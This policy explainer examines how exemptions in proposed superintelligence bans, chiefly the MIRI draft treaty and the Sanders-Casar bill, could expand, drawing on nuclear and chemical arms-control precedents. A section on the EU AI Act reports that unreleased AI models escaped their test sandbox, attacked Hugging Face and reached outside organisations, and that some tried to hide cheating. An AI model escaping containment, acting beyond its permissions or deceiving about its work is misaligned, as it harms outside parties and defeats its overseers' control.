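# How to Keep Exemptions from a Superintelligence Ban from Expanding

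## What a superintelligence ban would exempt, and how exemptions grow

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) that would outperform the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including designing better AI. A superintelligence ban is a law or treaty that forbids developing or deploying such a system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, published an example treaty in November 2025. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported bills in the United States and the United Kingdom.

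An exemption, or carve-out, permits activity that a ban would otherwise cover. Drafters write some exemptions into the ban itself and leave others for officials to grant later. If a superintelligent system is as dangerous as supporters of a ban believe, a rule that applies only once the system exists comes too late. The ban therefore has to cover the steps that lead to superintelligence, such as very large training runs and research into more powerful training methods. Some of those steps also produce useful medical and industrial tools that are nowhere near superintelligent, such as software that finds tumours on a scan, so the ban needs exemptions.

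Most proposals try to separate exempt systems from banned ones by distinguishing narrow from general-purpose AI. Narrow AI does one kind of task. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as an example of a model that is not general-purpose. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can go into many different products, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. But a narrow product often has a general model inside it. A hospital's diagnostic assistant, for example, may be a general-purpose model with a medical interface, and an exemption for the assistant can then become permission to train the model.

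Drafters accept this trouble for two reasons. First, a ban that stopped diagnostic tools or safer cars would lead to avoidable deaths. Second, hospitals, carmakers, manufacturers and the governments that answer to them are more likely to back a ban that leaves their own uses alone. In the *Summary* of its draft, MIRI acknowledges that AI has real benefits and that states do not want to fall behind their rivals, and the draft permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation. The AI Act, which does not ban superintelligence, exempts research for similar reasons. The recital reproduced by AI Act Explorer cites support for innovation and respect for the freedom of science.

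### Five routes of exemption creep

Exemption creep happens when an exemption comes to permit more over time. Suppose a treaty forbids everything except the uses or techniques on a permitted list. That list can loosen in five ways.

| Route | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New category | The parties add an entry to the list | A treaty that exempts medical diagnosis gains an entry for drug discovery |
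| Wider reading | Someone applies the old words to a case the drafters did not have in mind | A company calls its general chatbot a medical tool because doctors consult it |
| Volume | More activity takes place inside an existing entry | Ten exempt training runs a year become a thousand, too many for inspectors to check |
| Technical progress | The entry stays the same while the systems inside it become more capable | An exempt driving model acquires general planning skills as its makers enlarge it |
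| Routine renewal | Officials extend an expiring exemption without examining it | A three-year permit for a factory model renews on a form that nobody reads |

The EU's AI Act offers a mild example of a new category being added. As adopted in 2024, it included support measures focused particularly on small and medium-sized firms. The version in force since July 2026 adds "small mid-cap" firms, which have outgrown that definition. The reason given on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, is that these firms face administrative burdens similar to those of smaller ones. Support under a regulation is a much smaller matter than permission under a ban, but the same argument would work just as well for expanding a permitted list. Moving the boundary doesn't settle the argument, because whoever is now just outside it can also point to their similarity to those just inside.

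Adding an exempt category requires a decision that opponents can vote against, but technical progress can expand existing exemptions without one. MIRI's draft restricts research as well as large training runs because, MIRI argues, better algorithms and hardware keep making it easier to train a dangerous system. The same progress makes exempt systems more capable. Use-based exemptions, which are defined by a system's purpose rather than its capabilities, are the most exposed. For example, an exemption for "medical diagnosis" doesn't limit how capable the diagnostic system can be. An exemption for "scientific discovery" is even more exposed, because scientific discovery includes AI research.

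### A wider reading: the EU's research exemption

The AI Act provides the clearest recent case of a dispute over how to read an exemption. Article 2(8), in the text published by the Council of the EU, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model until someone places it on the market or puts it into service. The article expressly excludes testing in real-world conditions from this exemption.

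In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their sandbox, a closed test environment, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to MLex (2026), the models acted without human direction. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had reached three outside organisations during testing. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that the AI Office had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient and had sent formal requests for information.

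Whether the Act applies to these events depends on whether the exemption covers them. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which reports on the interview, also quotes him calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

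The Act's definitions give this view considerable support. "Placing on the market" means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, or for the provider's own use in the EU, for its intended purpose. Nobody supplied the escaped agents to anyone, and their makers presumably didn't intend them to break into Hugging Face. Even the limit on real-world testing helps the Commission less than it might seem to, because Article 3(57) describes such testing as temporary, outside the laboratory, and done to gather data and check conformity with the Act. That sounds like a planned trial rather than an accident.

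The European Commission has given somewhat different accounts of when the AI Act's research exemption ends. In its general guide to the Act, it places research, development and prototyping before release outside the regulation. In September 2026 it told MLex that internal use of a model, including the kind of testing OpenAI and Anthropic had done, might count as market placement, and that it would judge each incident separately. On that account, the exemption could end while a model was still inside the company, before anything went wrong. By October an unnamed official told Euronews that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face.

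Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had worked through the September argument some months before the incidents. "Putting into service" includes supply for a provider's own use, so a company that deploys a model for its own staff in the EU has arguably put it into service, and Article 2(8) no longer applies. Pistillo still calls the coverage of internal use an open question and finds it unclear which pre-deployment activities the exemption covers. Pistillo also reads Article 55 of the Act, together with its code of practice, as requiring providers of covered models to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. The Commission may now hold a similar view. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment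 during internal research. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

The case shows how an exemption could grow, though no court has ruled, so it is too early to say that this one has. The wording of Article 2(8) is the same in the 2024 text and the July 2026 version, but the activity called testing has changed. In 2024 it seldom involved agents able to break out of the test. If Scannell is right, the exemption now covers attacks on outside companies, which Scannell says the law "never envisaged". Scannell does not recommend this as policy, and told MLex that the Act is not enough to regulate the most advanced models. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that legislators would have to update the law if the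 broad reading holds. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, denies that anyone can read the Act as leaving a "regulatory black hole" around an escaped agent. Uuk may be right, but a treaty is in a weak position if it depends on such arguments after an agent has escaped.

Better drafting could have avoided part of the quarrel. Pistillo compares the AI Act with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which also regulates scientific research more lightly. REACH defines that research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. If the AI Act had also required controlled conditions, a breakout would have been strong evidence that the exemption did not apply, whatever the company called the activity. The tonnage limit has no obvious counterpart in AI, and Pistillo doubts how far a limit on scale should carry over,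 since some pure science is enormous. Purpose alone does not determine whether the exemption should apply either. A finding from pure research may be used to train the next commercial model, so the line between research and product development is unclear even when everyone acts in good faith.

### Four questions for every device

Treaty drafters have five main ways to keep exemptions from expanding. A capability ceiling limits what an exempt system can do, or how much computation its makers may use to train it, whatever the system is for. A sunset clause ends an exemption on a set date unless the parties renew it. Re-justification requires the holder of an exemption to prove again at intervals that it is needed and safe. Voting rules determine how hard it is to change the permitted list. Scientific review bodies examine exemptions and either advise the parties or decide for them.

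None of the five devices is likely to block every route by which exemptions grow. A strict voting rule, for example, makes it hard to add an exempt category, but it doesn't stop a driving model from becoming more capable within a category the parties approved years ago.

The exemption in Article 2(8) of the AI Act has no end date, so it continues until legislators change it, and those who want it narrower have to assemble a majority. If an exemption has an expiry date, those who want to keep it have to assemble the majority instead. International bodies often fail to agree, so the default outcome, which holds if the parties make no decision, may settle more cases than votes do.

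Who bears the burden of proof matters most when evidence is poor, and evidence about what an AI system can do often is. In the EU dispute, the Commission has to prove that the exemption had ended, using information that the companies hold. A treaty could instead require the exemption's holder to show that a system is still narrow and contained.

A device that depends on diplomats meeting every few years will mostly be used to judge AI systems that their makers have already replaced. The AI Act, as adopted, provides for a general review after five years and every four years after that. Its yearly review covers only the lists of high-risk systems and prohibited practices. Pistillo cites Kwa and colleagues (2025), who found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would grow more than a hundredfold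 in the four years between general reviews, and the problem would remain even if growth were slower.

### Coalition cost

A device can do well on all four questions and still be a mistake, because it may drive away the states, industries and publics that the exemption was meant to win over. This loss of support is the device's coalition cost. An exemption wins support because it is secure. A company that expects to sell diagnostic software for fifteen years will invest on that expectation, and its government will sign because of it. If the exemption may lapse in three years, or a panel may withdraw it, the promise is weaker and some of the support is lost. How much is lost depends on whom the device affects. A ceiling far above anything a hospital needs has almost no effect on the hospital, whereas an expiry date applies to harmless and dangerous systems alike. Leaving exemptions unguarded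 also loses support, since states that gave up general-purpose AI for the sake of the ban have little reason to stay once they see rivals building it under a medical label.

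## What the published drafts and bills say about exemptions

MIRI's draft agreement gives officials wide power to grant exemptions and doesn't require anyone to re-examine an exemption afterwards. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published the full text, with notes on their reasons, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They describe it as an illustration and its numbers as best guesses, so negotiators might change a great deal. But they think superintelligence could kill everyone, which gives them more reason than most drafters to keep exemptions tight. If their draft leaves gaps, an agreement that trade ministries have bargained over will probably leave more.

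Two bodies run the treaty. The Executive Council starts with the United States and China as members and can admit others. It decides by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work of setting technical rules and coordinating inspections, under a Director-General whom the Council appoints for four years. Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

### The training ban and its exemption clause

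Article IV forbids any AI training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. That is slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the government concerned must first report the training code, the data and the expected computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China, physically present at the data centre, must then approve the run in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and around two years to perform 10^24.

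Article IV(4) lets the technical body authorise "specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe by the Director ...". A carveout can create a presumption that the technical body will approve training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It can also permit training above 10^24 FLOP, which the treaty otherwise forbids, as long as the technical body oversees it.

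Article IV(4) sets no upper limit on exempted training runs. Once the technical body lets a medical model exceed 10^24 FLOP, nothing in the clause prevents the exemption from covering a run a thousand times larger. Careful officials would write a limit into each exemption, but the treaty doesn't require it. It also doesn't define "safe" or specify what evidence the Director-General should demand. The exemptions for self-driving and medicine are defined by use, but the final catch-all doesn't name a purpose.

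Other parts of Article IV probably still bind an exempt developer. The technical body keeps an "AI Technique Whitelist" of permitted training methods, and any training run above 10^22 FLOP may use only those methods. Article IV(4) doesn't lift this requirement. On a plain reading, a carmaker with permission to train an enormous driving model would still have to use whitelisted methods. This limit is useful because the exemption would allow greater scale without also allowing new methods. But the whitelist doesn't restrict methods by purpose, so if the technical body adds a technique because hospitals need it, every developer training above 10^22 FLOP can use it too.

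The draft doesn't settle whether the inspectors, who represent the United States and China, must still sign off on an exempt run. Article IV(4) creates a presumption of approval "from the CTB", the technical body. If the inspectors must sign off, two rival governments review each exempt run afresh, which is a stronger check than anything in the exemption clause itself. Otherwise, the exemption removes that check.

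The technical body can also pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring shows worrying capabilities or behaviour. This is the closest the draft comes to limiting what exempt systems can do. A pause depends on officials recognising the danger, and the treaty doesn't list the capabilities that should trigger one.

The treaty also exempts models trained before it takes effect. People may keep using these models, whatever their size, but may not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were above the main ceiling in mid-2025. Developers had released many of them for anyone to download, so stopping their use was not feasible. The exempt group grows for as long as negotiations last, but no new model can join it once the treaty is in force. Scher and colleagues accept the risk because the models of August 2025 did not obviously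 seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They warn that if developers build a model that can automate much of AI research before a treaty takes effect, the treaty will have to control how people use models as well as how they train them.

### The research exemption

The draft forbids training above 10^22 FLOP unless its methods are on the whitelist, but it allows research unless a restriction applies. Article VIII restricts only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. Its examples include better ways to train general-purpose systems, training spread across unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent, but the Act was stricter. It restricted all data on making atomic weapons until the Atomic Energy Commission decided that publication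 would do no harm.

Article VIII(2) permits and encourages research for specific applications, including drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, provided the research does not "advance general cognitive capabilities". This protects better than Article IV(4) because it adds a capability test to a list of purposes. A laboratory that relabelled its work on general reasoning as drug discovery would still fail the test.

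The draft words the test in two ways. Article VIII(1) leaves application-specific research unrestricted if it doesn't advance general capabilities "toward ASI levels" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Article VIII(2) leaves out those three words. Suppose a company makes its models somewhat better at general reasoning while building a tool to design drugs. The work doesn't qualify for the exemption under Article VIII(2), but the company can argue that the models are nowhere near superintelligence, so the work is unrestricted under Article VIII(1). Many such improvements could add up to a large advance in general capabilities.

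The technical body's Research Controls division decides such cases. It interprets the boundary, sorts restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work they must prohibit, and can change the definitions. Researchers, organisations and governments may all ask it to do so. The procedure makes sense, because a hospital whose work is blocked needs somewhere to ask. But those who want a wider exemption have a product that depends on the answer, while the people it would endanger may never hear of the request.

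### What happens if nobody decides

Under the MIRI draft, an exemption needs no vote and stands unless the United States or China vetoes it. The exemption clause sets no expiry date for exemptions, and the treaty has unlimited duration. If both governments are busy with other matters, or both have carmakers that want the exemption, it takes effect and stays in force.

The veto can also protect an exemption that has become dangerous. Suppose the technical body exempts driving models in the treaty's first year and finds in the fifth that they can write software and plan long projects. The Director-General moves to end the exemption. Because ending it is a decision of the technical body, either government can veto it. One does, because it now has a large industry that depends on these models, and the exemption continues. The other government might try to veto the original grant, since Article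 III sets no deadline for a veto, but the draft doesn't make clear whether a veto four years after the grant would count. Each new Council member would add another veto, making exemptions harder both to grant and to end.

Emergency restrictions have the opposite default. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the size below which chip clusters go unmonitored, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either member can block approval. A deadlock between Washington and Beijing would therefore remove an emergency restriction but leave an exemption in place. There is a fair case for the thirty-day limit, since neither government is likely to let an international official bind it indefinitely, but that doesn't explain why exemptions should get better treatment.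 Lowering the training threshold might not affect an exempt system, because the exemption can permit training above the threshold, whatever its level.

Changing the treaty's articles is harder because amendments need Council consensus, and the Council may ignore recommendations from other parties. Granting an exemption under Article IV(4) isn't an amendment, so this requirement doesn't apply to it. The requirement does, however, make it harder to narrow the wording of Article IV(4) later, including the catch-all.

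All parties are invited to a review conference three years after the treaty takes effect and every three years after that. Scher and colleagues concede that the interval may need to be shorter. The conference assesses the treaty as a whole and is not required to review individual exemptions. Under Article XIII, the technical body may also test models from declared training runs to learn whether the thresholds or research restrictions need revising. Neither procedure requires exemption holders to justify their exemptions again.

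The draft places the burden of proof on developers who have no exemption. Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the Article IV limits without the technical body's explicit authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Authorisation removes that presumption and has no end date, so a developer has to persuade the technical body only once. After that, anyone who doubts the exemption has to make the case against it.

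One provision in the draft, Article VI, could limit the volume of exempt activity. It allows the Council to cap the yearly production of AI chips, leaving room for replacements and "modest expansion for approved applications". The cap is meant to keep a state from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty, but it would also slow the growth of exempt uses by making them compete for the same chips. The cap is optional, and both governments would have to agree on it.

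### The authors' reasons

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do. They chose to limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Computation is fairly easy to define and measure, though it may not be a good measure of danger.

Their argument is sound for the ban, which has to stop a dangerous run before it begins. It is weaker for exemptions, because inspectors can test an exempt model once its training ends. Article XIII gives the technical body the power to do this for declared runs, so the treaty could provide that an exemption ends if the tests find certain general abilities. Tests can miss these abilities, but using them is better than granting an exemption with no capability limit.

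The draft's procedures aim to make the treaty hard to weaken but quick to update, and these aims conflict. Scher and colleagues require consensus for amendments so that short-term pressure doesn't lead to looser thresholds or a weaker treaty. Because AI changes quickly, they also let the technical body change details quickly and keep the Council small. They worry, too, that officials might impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for little or no benefit.

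Exemptions follow the treaty's fast procedure, although the arguments for speed apply mostly to restrictions. If a researcher finds a way to train a dangerous model on a few dozen chips, the technical body may have days to respond. A new exemption is rarely that urgent. Patients lose something when a medical tool arrives six months late, and some may die. But the treaty rests on the belief that wrongly granting an exemption could kill everyone, and if so, a slower procedure for exemptions is worth the delay.

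### An earlier version with a different default

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, carries an earlier version of the treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. This version sets the same computation limits and names the same exempt uses. It differs mainly in who decides on exemptions. An exemption needs a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council as well as the Director-General's judgement that the activity is safe. The Executive Council has fifteen members, five of them the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten elected, and none has a veto.

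A two-thirds rule means little in a council of two, but the later draft could have kept the old default by requiring both governments to vote yes. Either government could then block an exemption by doing nothing, whereas under a veto the exemption passes unless a government objects. A government may do nothing because it is undecided, distracted, or unwilling to offend its rival with a public refusal.

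The earlier version probably also makes exemptions easier to end than to grant. It has no specific rule for withdrawing one, but the Council decides all but a few listed matters by simple majority. Eight of fifteen members could then end an exemption that ten had to approve. But ten governments could also trade votes and pass an exemption over the objections of the United States and China, which know the most about advanced AI.

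The earlier version is looser in other respects. It treats a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP as approved if the treaty's agency doesn't respond within thirty days, though the agency can extend that period as often as it likes. The later draft requires the inspectors' written consent instead, and adds the whitelist of techniques. Exemptions are therefore easier to obtain under the later draft, even though it makes ordinary mid-sized training harder to start.

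They also relaxed the rules on research. The earlier Article VIII restricted any change to the methods behind the most advanced models that would make them more capable or efficient, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. It contained no exemption for medicine or drug discovery. Amendments were harder to pass. Every party had to accept an amendment unless the Council recommended it, in which case it passed if no party rejected it within 90 days.

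### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a US bill on 23 September 2026. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists no exemptions. Harmless AI stays legal because it falls outside the definitions of what the bill bans or pauses.

The permanent ban covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first test sets a lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence, since matching humans is enough. Because of the wording on modification, the ban would apply to the hospital assistant with a general-purpose model inside if removing the medical interface exposed a system with human-level abilities in many fields, whatever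 the hospital uses it for.

A separate pause covers "advanced AI" until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has set safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), developers would then have to submit plans before building a system and obtain final approval before releasing it to the public. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and expressed hope for "medical breakthroughs". Some of those breakthroughs may need advanced systems, which the pause would stop. Medical companies would then have good reason to argue for a narrow definition of "advanced", and officials who agreed would widen what the law permits without granting an exemption.

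Roll Call also reported a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. This list works as a capability ceiling, so even a driving model would break the rule if it acquired one of these abilities. Read literally, the list covers a great deal. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had tried to hide their cheating, so at least one laboratory already had models that could deceive. A ban that broad would soon bring requests for exemptions, and the summary provides no procedure for them.

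The sponsors' documents also differ on what should happen to a system that falls under the ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, lists systems that can subvert shutdown commands among those the bill would ban. In this summary, the new department supervises the removal of that capability, which suggests that the developer could keep the rest of the system. If so, how much the bill permits would depend on when the department considers a capability removed.

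The bill's pause continues by default if Congress never funds the department or the department never finishes its rules. Companies that want to build advanced AI therefore have to push for the rules, whereas under the MIRI draft the people worried about an exemption have to push for its removal. The summary gives no expiry date for release approvals, but the department would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their lives, so officials could notice if an approved product later became dangerous. A board of AI experts would provide independent scientific advice, but the department would make the decisions. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

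| Device | MIRI draft (November 2025) | Earlier version on the book's site | Sanders-Casar bill (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability ceiling | 10^24 FLOP, but an exemption can exceed it without limit | The same | Bans systems by what they can do, including "precursor" abilities |
| Sunset clause | None for exemptions; emergency restrictions lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them | None for exemptions; emergency restrictions lapse after 30 days without a Council majority | None listed for release approvals; the pause on advanced AI lasts until rules exist |
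| Re-justification | None for exemptions; inspectors approve each run above 10^22 FLOP, though perhaps not exempt ones | None; 30 days of silence approves a mid-sized run | Plans before development and approval before release, with no repeat listed |
| Voting rule | The technical body grants an exemption unless the United States or China vetoes it | Two-thirds of a fifteen-member Council must approve an exemption | The department approves systems; the summary lists no exemption procedure |
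| Review body | The technical body may test models; no independent panel | The agency's own staff may test models; no independent panel | An expert board advises the department |

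## Capability ceilings that apply whatever the use

Under the MIRI draft, a developer with an exemption can train past the limit that applies to everyone else. A capability ceiling would remove that privilege by requiring an exempt system to serve a permitted use and also stay under a limit that applies whatever the use. If a company relabels its general chatbot as a medical tool, officials might accept the label, but relabeling doesn't change the model's size, so a model above the ceiling would still be forbidden.

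Purpose has become a weak test on its own because general-purpose models now do specialised scientific work. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 agents running on Claude, its general-purpose model, had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quoted a former Copenhagen researcher who considered the finding essentially the same as his old team's unpublished work and suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. An exemption for "scientific discovery" would cover the project whoever deserves the credit, and the model it used also writes software.

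Relabelling an activity to fit an exemption is useful only when the exemption permits something the ordinary rules forbid. Nuclear and chemical weapons negotiators reduced the incentive to relabel by limiting quantities even for permitted purposes.

### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union experimented with nuclear explosives, hoping to use them to raise the output of gas fields, hollow out storage caverns and dig canals. These devices complicated arms control because their technology was essentially the same as that of weapons, as the White House acknowledged in a 1976 release, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*.

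The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned every nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in space and under water, whatever its purpose. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* quotes the reason Acting Secretary of State George Ball gave President Kennedy, which was that peaceful explosions were hard to tell from weapon tests without additional controls. Underground explosions stayed legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border.

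In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the size of underground weapon tests. Timerbaev (2007), a member of the Soviet delegation, recalls the talks in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*. The two sides wrote the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in about three weeks, leaving the yield limit blank. Soviet weapons agencies wanted a graded quota, with one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on down. The delegation set the idea aside, partly because such a complex scheme would have needed stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept. A former American official told Timerbaev that the US military wanted 600 kilotons and that Henry Kissinger thought this too high. Nixon eventually proposed 150 kilotons, and Brezhnev agreed.

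The 150-kiloton limit was a political bargain. Both sides gave up fairly little by accepting it, since they had almost finished developing their largest warheads, but it did ban tests that both had been conducting. By Timerbaev's figures, the United States carried out seven tests above 150 kilotons between 1969 and 1973, and the Soviet Union carried out 18.

Article III of the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty exempted peaceful nuclear explosions and left them to a later agreement. The Soviet Union wanted this exemption because its civil programme was still growing, whereas the United States had carried out its last peaceful explosion in 1973. Until the later agreement existed, the exemption had no upper limit, much like the exemption clause in the MIRI draft. Timerbaev concedes that a government could have passed off weapon tests as peaceful explosions.

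Closing this gap took eighteen months. The *PNE Treaty* (1976), which covers peaceful nuclear explosions (PNEs), forbids any individual explosion above 150 kilotons, the same limit as for weapon tests. It also forbids any explosion that "does not carry out a peaceful application", so the purpose still has to be genuine. It allows a group of explosions with a combined yield of up to 1,500 kilotons, but only if the other side can identify each one and determine its yield.

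The negotiators also avoided making the rules depend on intentions. Under the protocol to the 1974 treaty, any underground explosion at a declared weapons test site counts as a weapon test, and any explosion elsewhere falls under the rules for peaceful ones. Inspectors therefore need to establish only an explosion's location and yield.

Larger peaceful explosions faced more scrutiny. The government responsible had to report the purpose, place, date and expected yield of every explosion in advance, and had to give more detail above 50, 75 and 100 kilotons. If a group explosion exceeded 150 kilotons in total, observers from the other country could lower instruments into the holes to measure each device. According to the White House release, the Soviet Union had never before permitted this kind of on-site observation under an arms control agreement.

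Two further clauses kept the exemption from expanding again. The parties agreed to consider larger individual explosions "at an appropriate time to be agreed", so the limit stayed at 150 kilotons unless both governments chose to raise it. Neither party could leave the 1976 treaty while the 1974 treaty remained in force, so a government couldn't remove the limit on its own peaceful explosions while keeping the limit on its rival's weapon tests.

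The limit took years to become legally binding. According to *TTBT*, a treaty guide from the Federation of American Scientists, the White House held the 1974 treaty back from the Senate until negotiators had finished its 1976 companion, and for many years neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified either treaty. Both announced in 1976 that they would observe the 150-kiloton limit anyway. The 1976 treaty entered into force in December 1990, after the Soviet programme had ended. That programme carried out 124 peaceful explosions between 1965 and 1988. Timerbaev puts most of them at small yields and the largest at up to 140 kilotons, which suggests that a ceiling can stop an exemption from exceeding the main rule without making the exemption useless. The 1996 test-ban treaty, still not in force, went further by banning nuclear explosions of any size and purpose.

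The comparison makes a limit on AI look more dependable than it is in one respect, because FLOP measure the computation that goes into a model rather than the model's capability. The same number of FLOP has produced more capable models every year. Kilotons measure the explosion itself, so 150 kilotons did as much damage in 1990 as in 1974.

### Chemical weapons by weight

The *Chemical Weapons Convention* (official text from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons) lists the most dangerous chemicals, including nerve agents, in its Schedule 1. States may make or hold them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. "Protective" covers work on defences against chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks. A state must also limit the types and quantities to what the purpose can justify, and it may never hold more than one tonne in total or acquire more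 than one tonne in any year.

Smaller limits apply to the places where people make these chemicals.

| Where | Permitted purposes | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" per state | All four | No reaction vessel above 100 litres; no more than 500 litres in total among vessels larger than 5 litres |
| One further facility | Protective | 10 kg a year |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg a year each |
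| Laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g a year each, with no declaration or inspection |

Protective work is the purpose closest to military use, and the Convention allows it in only two places and excludes it from the lighter rules for laboratories. The drafters used purpose to tighten a quantity limit, never to lift it. A tonne of nerve agent could still kill a great many people, but it is hard to run a chemical weapons programme within the exemption.

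If each laboratory and factory had its own ceiling, a state could multiply its stock by opening more of them. The Convention prevents this with a national total, so a hundred facilities making 10 kg each would use up the state's whole tonne. An AI treaty that limits only the size of each training run lacks this protection, because ten thousand small exempt runs would all comply. A yearly national cap on exempt training compute would be the closest equivalent to the tonne.

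The limit on reaction vessels, by contrast, restricts how fast a facility could produce a dangerous quantity if its owners decided to cheat, since small vessels that can't run continuously are poorly suited to making weapons. Scher and colleagues apply much the same reasoning to AI when they limit unmonitored chip clusters to the equivalent of 16 H100s, too few to complete a prohibited run quickly.

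The exemption for Schedule 1 chemicals has grown at least once. States normally have to give 30 days' notice before sending these chemicals abroad. An amendment that took effect in 1999 lets them give notice at the time of transfer when they send saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, for medical or diagnostic purposes. The drafters accepted the same kind of argument that loosens other exemptions, that hospitals need this and the delay does no good, but they limited the amendment to quantities of 5 milligrams or less.

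The parties also added chemicals to Schedule 1, in changes that took effect in June 2020. The OPCW (2020) advised governments to check whether their national laws covered the new entries. The one-tonne limit applies to all Schedule 1 chemicals together, so new entries count toward the same tonne.

### What an AI ceiling could measure

AI has no unit that measures danger as well as kilotons or grams do. The proposals base their ceilings on training compute, inference speed, tested capabilities, or a judgement of how general and autonomous a system is.

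Training compute is a useful basis for a ceiling because officials can know it in advance. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposed a hard cap of 10^27 FLOP on the computation behind any AI model, whatever its purpose. The cap is a thousand times the main limit in the MIRI draft, and it exceeded the compute of any model trained at the time. Aguirre, who is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, wants to use the cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and liability and licensing to manage weaker systems. A treaty that bans the steps towards superintelligence would probably need a much lower ceiling on exemptions.

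Any compute limit depends on what developers have to count. Companies often "distil" a large model, which means training a smaller one on its outputs. If only the small model's training counted, a company could build an enormous model in a permissive country, distil it, and present the result as a modest medical tool. Aguirre would add the large model's compute to the small one's total, along with any computation used to prepare the training data. The MIRI draft prevents developers from shrinking the count by using less precise arithmetic. It counts the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit number format, whichever is higher.

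A compute limit can also vary with the subject. Aguirre suggests that an expert virology system should face more scrutiny even if it is narrow and takes no actions of its own. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report training above 10^26 FLOP and set a lower threshold for biological models. Those thresholds only triggered reports, but a treaty could set ceilings the same way. A system's purpose could then make the rule stricter but never looser, as with protective work on chemicals.

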